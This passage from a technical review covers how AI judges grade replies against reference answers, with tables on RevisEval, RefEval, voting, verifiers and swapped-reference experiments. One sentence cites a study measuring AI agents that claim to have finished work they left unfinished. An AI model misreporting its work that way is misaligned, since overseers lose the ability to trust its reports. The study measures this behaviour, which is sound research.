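2. The judge J grades the original reply with the revision as the reference: s = J(y | x, a, r*).

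For example, a user asks for 15°C in Fahrenheit and the candidate replies "77°F". The reviser changes this to "59°F", so the judge sees two short replies that differ only in the number. To compare two candidates, the method picks one at random to revise. The reviser also sees the other for ideas, with a warning that it may not be better. In the "Happy, Joyful" case, the revision was "Emotions", and the judge chose the second candidate.

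The researchers also tried merging both candidates into one revision, but this produced muddled text. When they revised each candidate separately, the comparison favored whichever one the judge's reference came from.

The next table shows the share of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as both reviser and judge, chose the reply that people preferred. AlpacaFarm contains varied, open-ended instructions. LLMBar tests whether a judge can pick the reply that follows the instruction precisely. The other reply is often worse but looks better.

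| Test set | No reference | Judge's own reply | Revised candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turns | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |
| Average | 74.9% | 76.4% | 78.1% |

Using the judge's own reply as the reference made grading worse on AlpacaFarm, where good replies vary most. It worked slightly better than a revision on LLMBar, where the instruction often has one right reply. The gains from revision are modest, but they don't come only from the extra computation, since three rounds of grading without a reference, followed by a majority vote, did worse than revision on all three sets.

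Revisions had their largest lead over human-written references in stories. When GPT-4 Turbo scored short story endings, the rank correlation between its scores and human scores was 0.333 with no reference, 0.249 with a human-written ending as the reference, and 0.353 with a revision. In translation, where the human reference is already close to the candidate, the two kinds of reference helped about equally.

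However, references do not always hurt the grading of open-ended writing. *RAVEL* (2026) tested a judge on pairs of model-written texts that people had scored. For complete pieces of writing, the judge's preferences matched the human ones 92% of the time with both a reference and a rubric (a list of grading criteria), 72% without the rubric and 56% without the reference. The sample may be small, since every percentage is an even number, which would happen with 50 pairs per task. But the 36-point drop without the reference is too large to be explained by chance.

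### Errors that survive the revision

In RevisEval, the reviser may miss a mistake. If it returns an incorrect "77°F" unchanged, the candidate matches its reference perfectly and the judge is likely to give it full marks. A reference written in advance, like those in MT-Bench, would avoid this problem because its author never saw the wrong number.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the danger is small when the judge compares two replies. Suppose the first reply contains an error, E, and two good parts, G₁ and G₂, and the second contains G₁, G₂ and another good part, G₃. If the error survives revision, the reference contains E, G₁, G₂ and G₃. Each reply then contains three of those four parts, so the reference gives neither an advantage, and the judge is no worse off than without a reference.

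This works only if the parts count equally and the reviser takes G₃ from the second reply. In a math problem, the error may be the final answer, and a revision can't contain two final answers. If the reviser keeps the wrong one, the reference supports the wrong reply. The argument also doesn't cover cases with only one reply, because there is no second reply to supply the missing part.

To show that revisions remove errors, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the correctness of LLMBar replies and their revisions from 1 to 5. The replies averaged 3.2 and the revisions 4.75. This is encouraging, but a model's rating is weak evidence about the errors that models overlook. Their results on JudgeBench, where the judge must find the factually or logically correct reply, are more informative. With revisions, GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy rose from 52.6% to 63.7%, but its accuracy in mathematics fell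 from 69.6% to 64.3%. GPT-4o also improved overall, but fell from 35.7% to 33.3% in coding. A missed error would do the most harm in those two subjects, though the drops are small and GPT-4 Turbo improved in coding.

On GPQA, revisions worked better as references than the judge's own answers. GPT-4o reached 70.9% with revisions, only 1.5 points more than with no reference, so on very hard questions the method mostly avoids harm.

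RevisEval's references are also harder to check before use than a fixed reference, because nobody is going to read 1,600 revisions. Each model faces a different standard, so a low score may reflect a weak reply or an ambitious revision. RevisEval works best for open-ended instructions, where a fixed reference would mislead and no single fact decides the grade.

### Using more than one reference

If a question has several good answers, the evaluator can write several references, but they need to differ in content. Zhang and colleagues tried an earlier method, Div-Ref, in which a model paraphrases a human reference ten times and the judge's ten scores are averaged. For story endings, where all ten paraphrases describe the same ending, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.249 to 0.274, still below the 0.333 that the judge reached with no reference. On news summaries, where good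 replies have more in common, the correlation rose from 0.400 to 0.438, higher than with the revision (0.412) or no reference (0.390).

The researchers also extended RevisEval to five revisions, each aimed at one quality such as accuracy or depth, and took a majority vote over the five verdicts. On MT-Bench, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people from 83.0% to 84.1%, or about 14 more pairs out of 1,284. Each comparison needs ten model calls instead of two, which is a lot of extra computation for such a small gain.

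The right way to combine scores from several references depends on how the references differ. If they are alternative answers, the reply should get the score of its best match. Suppose the user asks for a prime number below 20 and the references are 7, 11 and 13. The reply "11" matches one of them and deserves full marks, but averaging would give it only a third. Averaging makes sense when the references are different wordings of the same answer, because it reduces the influence of any one wording.

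### References that go out of date

Some references are correct only for a while. For example, Lyu and colleagues use an instruction to list the five most cited AI papers from 2022. The right list can change from month to month as papers gain citations, and a model that gives the current list will fail if the reference is out of date. The evaluator can prevent this by putting a date in the question ("as of 1 June 2024"), as long as the tested models can be expected to know the facts for that date.

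The reference for Abigail's lease is harder to keep up to date, because the calculation depends on an accounting standard that may change. If the evaluator stores each reference with its date and the rule or source behind it, they can find every reference that relies on the standard when it changes, without rereading all 160.

A reference can also become outdated as models improve. GPT-4's replies were a high standard in 2023, but a judge that rewards closeness to them in 2026 may mark down a reply for being better. One easily spotted warning sign is that several strong models give the same answer and all fail against the same reference. The models may share a mistake, but a person should check the reference before trusting the grade, which would have taken a minute in the triangle example.

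## Instructing the judge and turning its verdicts into a score

The evaluator's prompt for the judge contains the user's instruction, the reference response, one or two candidate replies, the grading criteria and the format for the verdict. Labels should mark where each text starts and ends so the judge doesn't confuse the candidate with the reference. To grade a reply from a later turn, the judge needs the whole conversation. When Zheng and colleagues put the two turns of an MT-Bench conversation in separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier reply that a follow-up referred to. Putting the complete conversations in one prompt greatly reduced the problem.

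The evaluator also has to tell the judge what the reference is for. The table paraphrases three published prompts. One is the MT-Bench rating prompt. Shi and colleagues wrote the other two, RefEval and RefMatch, for comparing two replies.

| | MT-Bench | RefEval | RefMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | Rate one reply for correctness and helpfulness | Choose the reply that follows the instruction better | Choose the reply more similar to the reference |
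| Use of the reference | Compare the reply with it, then find and correct mistakes | Check facts against it, and treat it as an example of following the instruction well | Work out which aspects of it the instruction makes essential, then match those |
| Content beyond the reference | No rule | Discourage it | Discourage it |
| Output | Short explanation, then a grade from 1 to 10 | Only the name of the better reply | Only the name of the more similar reply |

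Under RefEval and RefMatch, content that isn't in the reference counts against a reply, a rule that is easy to overlook. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and the reference says to boil vinegar and water in it and then rinse. If a candidate gives the same steps and adds a warning to let the kettle cool before rinsing, the warning counts against the reply, even though most people would welcome it. The rule makes sense when the reference contains everything a user could want, and it also guards against judges that favour long replies. Evaluators whose references are only examples of good replies should delete the rule.

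### How much of the gain comes from the reference

Shi and colleagues tested their prompts on 1,385 pairs of replies for which people had chosen the better one. The pairs came from five datasets: MT-Bench, HREF, InstruSum (summaries written to a user's specifications), and the ordinary and adversarial parts of LLMBar. The 11 open judges, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, compared each pair in both orders. The researchers averaged the judges' accuracy over the five datasets; guessing would score 50%.

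They also ran earlier prompts from LLMBar and HREF with and without the reference, so readers can separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the wording.

| Prompt | No reference | GPT-4o's reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (plain) | 72.3% | 74.0% | 1.7 |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% | 2.3 |
| Shi and colleagues' own, RefEval when it has a reference | 73.7% | 79.1% | 5.4 |
| RefMatch | – | 77.7% | – |

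The judge was 6.8 points more accurate with RefEval than with the plain prompt. Better general instructions account for 1.4 of those points, and the reference and the instructions for using it account for the other 5.4. Adding the same references to the older prompts raised accuracy by only about two points, so most of their value depended on telling the judge how to use them.

The 5.4-point figure may be a little high. The researchers list accuracies for each judge, which average 75.8% without the reference and 80.0% with it, a gain of 4.2 points. The choice of data also favours references. The researchers took five task categories from HREF and left out brainstorming, open questions and summarisation, partly because these are more subjective. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, references had helped a Llama judge in all five of the categories the researchers kept and hurt it in the three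 they left out.

On the MT-Bench pairs, the reference mostly made up for a drop in score caused by the new prompt. Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt scored 70.9%, below the plain prompt's 74.6%. It may have scored lower because it told the judge to prefer brief replies without explanations, which may not be what the people who judged MT-Bench wanted. RefEval reached 76.7% with the reference, but HREF's prompt reached 76.5% without one.

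Most of the gain went to weak judges. The table compares RefEval with the researchers' own reference-free prompt for seven of the 11 judges and for GPT-4o, which used references it wrote itself.

| Judge | No reference | RefEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 80.1% | 84.9% | +4.8 |
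| Qwen-2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 87.6% | +0.8 |

Llama-3.1 70B was already almost as accurate as GPT-4o, so a reference by GPT-4o could help it only a little. The same would be true of a leading judge from 2026. To help a strong judge, the reference has to be better than what the judge could write. Shi and colleagues tried this on the adversarial pairs by having an expert edit 23 of GPT-4o's references. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6%. These gains amount to only five or six pairs out of 319, and the 23 references came from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edits could raise its accuracy but not lower it.

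RefMatch is a poor fit for strong judges. It was the second-best prompt for the open models, but GPT-4o's score fell from 86.8% without a reference to 84.6% with RefMatch. A weak judge may do better by looking for similarity than by relying on its own understanding of the task. GPT-4o understood the task well enough that looking for similarity lowered its score.

### Choosing the form of the verdict

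The judge can give its verdict alone or explain itself first. MT-Bench's prompts ask for an explanation, while RefEval and RefMatch forbid one. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, asking for an explanation lowered the plain prompt's accuracy from 72.3% to 71.2%. But in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation.

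Models trained to reason at length before answering gain much more. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 4B, a small model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off, on pairs of replies in four categories. With reasoning off, it averaged 79.1%. Adding a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised this to 85.3%, using about 1.4 times the computation. Switching reasoning on instead raised it to 89.7%, using about 1.8 times. The smallest model in the family, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 52% without the reference and 51% with it, so a judge that small apparently can't make use of a good answer.

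Reasoning seems to matter less when the reference already contains the result. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had Qwen3 and Gemma-3 judges decide whether short answers matched a reference, and letting the judges reason first did not make them more accurate. Allowing reasoning is safer for long replies, and the explanations also help the evaluator see why a grade was wrong.

A yes-or-no verdict is enough for a reply that is either right or wrong. Degrees of quality need a scale, but a longer scale isn't necessarily more informative. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured whether people and models gave the same grades, not just the same ranking. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, which is close to MT-Bench's.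 But the best scale varied between tasks, and each task had only 25 items, so an evaluator should treat 0–5 as a starting point.

Shi and colleagues also had their judges grade each reply separately on a scale of 1 to 5 and counted the reply with the higher grade as the winner. The reference raised the average accuracy of the 11 open judges from 67.8% to 73.6%, and that of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. The open judges' 73.6% is still well below RefEval's 79.1% for direct comparison. Ties may explain part of the difference, since two replies of unequal quality can easily both get a 4.

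### Asking more than once

When the judge compares two replies, their order can change its choice, so evaluators usually run each comparison twice with the replies swapped. If the two verdicts conflict, Zheng and colleagues count the pair as a tie. Shi and colleagues average the accuracy of the two runs, so a pair with conflicting verdicts earns half a point. On a large test set, the evaluator can instead randomise the order and run each pair once.

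Verdicts can also change when the judge is given the same prompt again. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' replies to 500 prompts twice, using the same settings and with the judge's randomness set to zero. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the total score moved by only about one point. One run may therefore be enough to compare two models over hundreds of prompts, but it is a poor basis for claims about particular replies.

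To make individual verdicts more reliable, the evaluator can ask the judge several times and take the majority. If each verdict is right with probability 0.8 and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. It took about three votes to match that majority 90% of the time, and 11 to match it 95% of the time. Narrow questions need fewer votes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether an AI agent that had left work unfinished admitted this, didn't mention it or claimed to have finished. One verdict matched the majority of eight 97.7% of the time.

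*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) recommends starting with three to five votes. To check whether that many are needed, the evaluator can have the judge grade 50 replies five times each and count how many verdicts change. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a majority of three runs was more accurate than a typical single run, but switching off the randomness made judges less accurate, so it is not a good substitute for voting.

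A judge's verdicts change more when its prompt is reworded than when the same prompt is run again. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote four paraphrases of each of several judge prompts and measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two sets of verdicts. Agreement across five runs of an identical prompt, with almost no randomness, was 0.89. Across the paraphrases, average agreement fell to 0.40, compared with 0.80 for people using the same paraphrases. Grading answers for correctness against a reference was somewhat more stable, at 0.47, than grading open-ended replies with MT-Bench's prompt, at 0.28. Some of the drop may reflect real differences in meaning, because annotators rated the paraphrases as highly equivalent but not identical (76 out of 100).

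An evaluator should therefore settle the wording before looking at any model's score, keep it the same for every model and publish it. Combining verdicts from several wordings makes the result more stable. Using all five prompts costs five times as much as using one, but Subasic and colleagues' cheaper version gives 86% of the benefit for about twice the cost of one prompt.

Votes can also come from different judges. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, uses the majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Combining judges evens out differences in strictness, but they provide less information than the same number of independent judges because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*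 (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Among accurate frontier judges, the correlation was 0.56, so ten of those would be equivalent to fewer than two.

A shared reference can make judges agree more often, whether or not they are right. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, pairs of judges agreed 76.6% of the time without the reference and 81.4% with it. Some of the increase comes from greater accuracy, but if the reference is wrong, all the judges may make the same mistake. Using several different references reduces this risk. When Shi and colleagues ran the judge once per reference and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Putting three references into one prompt worked less well than separate votes.

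### Verifiers for short answers

If the reference is a number, a name or a multiple-choice letter, the judge only has to decide whether two short answers are equivalent. A *verifier* is a program or model built only to make this comparison.

The simplest verifiers apply fixed rules, such as converting 1/2 and 0.5 to the same form before comparing them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, found that when such programs accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time. But they recognise only 86% to 93% of the correct answers in mathematics, and 35% to 58% in general science, where wording varies more. (Acceptances aren't always safe. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.)

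*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based programs, general judges and models trained as verifiers. It used 1,000 reasoning questions, each with a reference, one correct reply and one incorrect reply, so guessing scores 50%. At least two people checked each reply. A harder set has 1,000 replies on which five judge models had split three to two.

| Grader | Standard set | Hard set |
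|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-3B (trained verifier) | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained verifier) | 92.6% | 87.9% |

On the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 replies are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o barely beat that, and a trained verifier with 3 billion parameters did much better. Qwen3-32B had an unfair disadvantage because it was one of the five models whose disagreements defined the set.

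Even good judges did much worse without the reference. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8% to 78.9% on the standard set. When judges had the reference, their remaining mistakes often came from failing to recognise equivalent answers. They rejected lists of values in a different order from the reference and correct formulas that the model had not simplified.

A verifier can be much smaller still. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained BERT-as-a-Judge, which has 210 million parameters, on about a million examples labelled by a larger model. It reads the question, the candidate reply and the reference, and returns a probability that the reply is correct rather than text. A probability above 0.5 counts as a pass. Each reply takes about a fifth of a second to grade on a laptop processor.

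| Task | Rules | BERT-as-a-Judge | Rules, with BERT-as-a-Judge if they find no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Answers from a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% | 89.9% |

These figures measure agreement with the model that labelled the training data, which gives BERT-as-a-Judge an advantage. But that model almost always agreed with people, so the advantage can't explain the large gaps. The verifier did about as well as general judges up to 70 times its size.

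Combining the rules with a verifier, as in the last column, improved little on the rules alone because the verifier received only replies in which the program could not find a final answer. It did not receive correct answers that the program found but rejected for their wording. An evaluator should instead keep the program's acceptances and send every rejection to a verifier or judge.

### From four replies to a score

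Suppose the user writes: "A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. How long does it take? Reply with only the number of minutes." The reference response is "155". The evaluator samples four replies from the tested model and gives the judge each one with the question, the reference and this instruction:

> Decide whether the reply gives the same journey time as the reference. Ignore its format and length. Explain your decision in one sentence, then write "match" or "no match" on the last line.

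The judge grades each reply's answer as correct or incorrect three times, and the majority verdict is final. A one-line program checks whether the reply consists only of digits. The verdicts in the table are invented.

| Candidate reply | Judge's votes | Correct? | Digits only? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | match, match, match | yes | yes | yes |
| The journey takes 155 minutes. | match, no match, match | yes | no | no |
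| 175 | no match, no match, no match | no | yes | no |
| It takes about three hours. | no match, no match, no match | no | no | no |
| **Score** | | **50%** | **50%** | **25%** |

If the judge gave a single verdict, the score would depend on how the question was worded. A judge asked only whether the answer matches the reference would give the model 50%, while one asked whether the reply follows the instruction precisely would give it 25%. A vague question, such as whether the reply is as good as the reference, could produce either score. Rating replies on a scale doesn't solve this, because a 3 out of 5 for the second reply would look the same as a 3 for a reply that was partly right and properly formatted.

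RefEval also doesn't settle which of the two middle replies is better, the one with the right number in the wrong format or the one with the wrong number in the right format. It counts both faults but doesn't rank them, so the evaluator has to add a rule, for instance that correctness comes first and format decides only between equally correct replies.

Separate marks are also more useful when the evaluator averages over many prompts. Here are two invented models on 100 prompts of this kind.

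| | Correct | Format followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Model B | 60% | 95% | 57% |

Model A and Model B get the same combined score. Model A answers most questions correctly but formats its replies poorly, while Model B formats its replies well but gets 40% of the answers wrong.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a case of this with Llama-3 70B. They had told the models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. In mathematics, the rule-based program scored Llama-3 70B 30.4 points too low, and 29.0 of those points came from replies in which the program couldn't find a final answer in that form. Those 29 points are a measurement error if the score is meant to show how good the model is at mathematics, but they reflect a real fault in the model if a developer's software has to read its answers automatically.

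## When the judge and the reference disagree

A judge's knowledge from training can conflict with the reference. Suppose a country gets a new prime minister after the judge's training ended. The reference contains the new name, but the judge would give the old one if asked without a reference. The answer a judge would give on its own is its *belief*, and a mismatch between that belief and the reference is a *reference-belief conflict*.

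The grade then depends on which of the two is right and which one the judge follows.

| | Judge follows the reference | Judge follows its belief |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right, belief wrong | Grades are correct | Right replies fail, and replies that share the judge's mistake may pass |
| Reference wrong, belief right | Right replies fail, and replies that repeat the reference's mistake pass | Grades are correct, but nobody learns that the reference is wrong |

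The faulty triangle reference in MT-Bench belongs in the bottom row. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of memory in long conversations, includes a case where overriding the reference gave the better grade. A model replied that an event took place on a Saturday, which fitted the conversation but not the reference. Two people marked the reply wrong, but the judge marked it correct and pointed out that the reference was inconsistent.

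Other overrides are harder to classify. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a user asks "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and one intended meaning is who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate replies that the boy and girl have no names, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepts this although it doesn't match the reference. The researchers checked 30 verdicts by hand, and this was the only error. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because a judge and a reference usually agree, so a small sample contains few conflicts.

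### Swapping the reference on purpose

*Judging Against the Reference* studies conflicts between judge and reference directly by creating them. The researchers took about 3,450 questions from four public sets: SciQ (science), NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and FreshQA (facts that may change). They replaced each reference with a wrong one in two ways. A *random swap* is another answer of the same type from the same set, such as a different person's name. A *plausible swap* is a believable mistake written by GPT-5. They kept a plausible swap only if all 13 judges considered it wrong.

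GPT-4o then wrote a reply to match each reference, which gives four pairings of reply and reference per question. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan and the random swap is Bing Russell. The last three columns show how often three judges gave the right verdict on each kind of pairing, over all the random swaps in SciQ.

| Reference | Reply | Right verdict | Qwen-3-30B | Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | GPT-5 |
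|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect | 97.4% | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect | 83.9% | 24.0% | 91.8% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | 14.7% | 92.7% | 98.8% |

"Right" here means right according to the reference, because the researchers had instructed the judges to grade against it. With N questions there are 2N verdicts under each kind of reference, so

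accuracy = number of right verdicts / 2N.

Accuracy with the original references, ACCᵒ, is the average of the first two rows of the table, and accuracy with the swapped references, ACCˢ, is the average of the last two. The researchers call ACCᵒ − ACCˢ the *reference-polarity accuracy gap*. For Qwen-3-30B, it is 98.6 − 49.3 = 49.3 points. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

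These are the SciQ results for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Original reference | Random swap | Gap | Gap with plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 3.5 |
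| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected most replies of both kinds, not because it was guessing. With a randomly swapped reference, it rejected 86.0% of the replies that matched the reference and 85.5% of those with the true answer. It seems to have accepted only replies that agreed with both the reference and the model's own answer, which is impossible when the two conflict. The small reasoning model made the opposite error. It accepted 92.7% of the replies that matched the swapped reference and 76.0% of those with the true answer, as if agreement with either were enough.

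The difference matters when the reference is right and the judge's own answer is wrong. A judge like GPT-4o then fails every model on the question, including those that answered correctly. A judge like the small reasoning model passes the correct models, but also those that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

### When a judge overrides the reference

The judges overrode references most often when there was strong reason to doubt them. Gaps were largest on SciQ, where the facts are stable and well known, and smallest on PopQA, where almost any name is a plausible answer to a "who" question. In FreshQA, gaps were larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Swapping in a famous person also produced larger gaps than swapping in an obscure one, presumably because a judge has enough information about someone like Dwayne Johnson to question the claim that he played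 the Elephant Man.

In a more direct test, the researchers used a judge's own answer as the swapped reference on questions where it differed from the original reference. For "Word that means separation of church and state", the original reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". The gap almost disappeared on NQ-Open. The judges could therefore follow a changed reference, and their failures elsewhere were not just trouble with the instructions or the output format.

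The researchers conclude that judges put their own knowledge ahead of the reference. That can't be the whole explanation, because in this test the *original* reference conflicts with the judge's answer. If the judge overrode the reference whenever they conflicted, accuracy should have been lower with the original references than with the swapped ones, but it was about the same. The judge may follow the reference when the judge is unsure or when the reference is also a reasonable answer, as "separationism" is.

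The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. On the random swaps in SciQ, telling it to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge reduced the gap from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Adding worked examples with swapped references left the gap almost unchanged at 49.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2, and taking a majority vote over several such answers gave 65.4. The researchers then read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was wrong, that the reply repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and then marked the reply incorrect.

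Reasoning did help with plausible swaps. Combined with voting, it reduced GPT-4o's gap from 22.0 to 11.8 points on SciQ and from 8.4 to 1.9 on FreshQA. None of the changes removed the gap completely.

### Whether the limitation is fundamental

The evidence supports a claim about the judges that failed, but the researchers describe the failure as a fundamental limitation of using language models as judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of question set and swap type, so a judge can detect that a reference is wrong and still grade by it. Size alone did not help, since Qwen-2.5-32B had a larger gap on SciQ than the 7B version. Training a model to reason helped, but much more in a large model. With random swaps on SciQ, it reduced the gap from 49.3 points to 13.8 in Qwen-3-30B, but only from 44.3 to 40.0 in Qwen-3-4B.

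The researchers argue that a judge should follow its instructions and grade against the reference it receives, even when that reference is absurd. One might also object that a human examiner whose answer key listed Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy would report a misprint rather than fail everyone who wrote Shere Khan. But facts change, correct answers can differ between regions, and some datasets deliberately include answers that contradict the real world. If a user sets a story in a world where Sydney is Australia's capital, a judge that accepts only Canberra will grade the conversation wrongly.

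The reply is persuasive about what a judge should do, but random swaps don't reliably show how often the judge will fail in these situations. An updated fact resembles a plausible swap, and GPT-4o's gap for plausible swaps on FreshQA was only 8.4 points. Fictional settings are closer to random swaps, so they need more care. The evaluator can state in the prompt that the reference describes a fictional world and check a few verdicts by hand.

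The objection is right that the judge's doubts are useful. An evaluator can keep them by asking the judge separately whether the reply matches the reference and whether the reference seems wrong. Only the first answer should affect the score. A person can read the doubts afterwards and correct any faulty references.

### Judges that follow a wrong reference

Newer experiments found that judges followed wrong references. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. When the researchers supplied deliberately false solutions, the models' marks moved further from the human marks, but the models still ranked the answers in much the same order as people did. Comparing only the rankings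 can therefore miss errors in the marks.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses software, such as the ID of a rental car. Four judges graded first with references that named the correct value, then with the same references after only that value was replaced with a wrong one. On two datasets whose wrong values came from real models' mistakes, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. On the third dataset, where the researchers made the wrong values by rule, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points.

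These results are compatible with the swapped-reference experiment. A judge has no basis for rejecting a wrong rental car ID, and a false physics solution can look reasonable. Both experiments with swapped values suggest that judges are more likely to follow a wrong reference when it is believable than when it is odd.

### Generous grading without a reference

An evaluator could avoid conflicts by leaving out the reference, but the judge would then have to rely on its prior knowledge. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first measured each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and comparison with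 human annotations showed that the changes were mostly improvements.

The 85% figure measures the effect of adding the reference, not of its position. An evaluator can test the effect of position by grading the same 50 replies twice, once with the reference before the candidate and once with it after. The evaluator should then use the same order for all grading.

Stronger judges grade less leniently, but they still need the reference. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about solar cells, with answers computed from a database of 45,441 devices. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. When the judges received the reference, they also received a rule for how far a number could differ from it and still count as correct.

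| Judge | Reference? | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Systems' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Without the reference, Claude's average accuracy estimate was close to the true 20.4%, but only because the wrong answers it accepted nearly offset the right answers it rejected. These errors did not cancel out for the best system, which queried the database. Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4% when it was actually 52.6%. The Qwen judges ranked the worst system first, although it was right only 4.2% of the time.

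*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without a reference as one that solves the question itself and compares answers. Suppose such a judge answers 70% of four-option questions correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts 70% of correct answers and 0.30 / 3 = 10% of wrong ones. The small Qwen judges accepted about half of the wrong answers, so they probably accepted many that they had not worked out themselves. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings similarly bunched near the top of the scale because most replies look good in isolation.

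Scores can also be higher without a reference because judges are too strict when they have one. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), all three tested models scored higher without the reference, and the paper suggests that judges who saw it were penalising trivial differences. On legal questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a judge with the official answers wrongly rejected 10.8% of all replies and wrongly accepted 0.9%.

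### Finding conflicts in a real dataset

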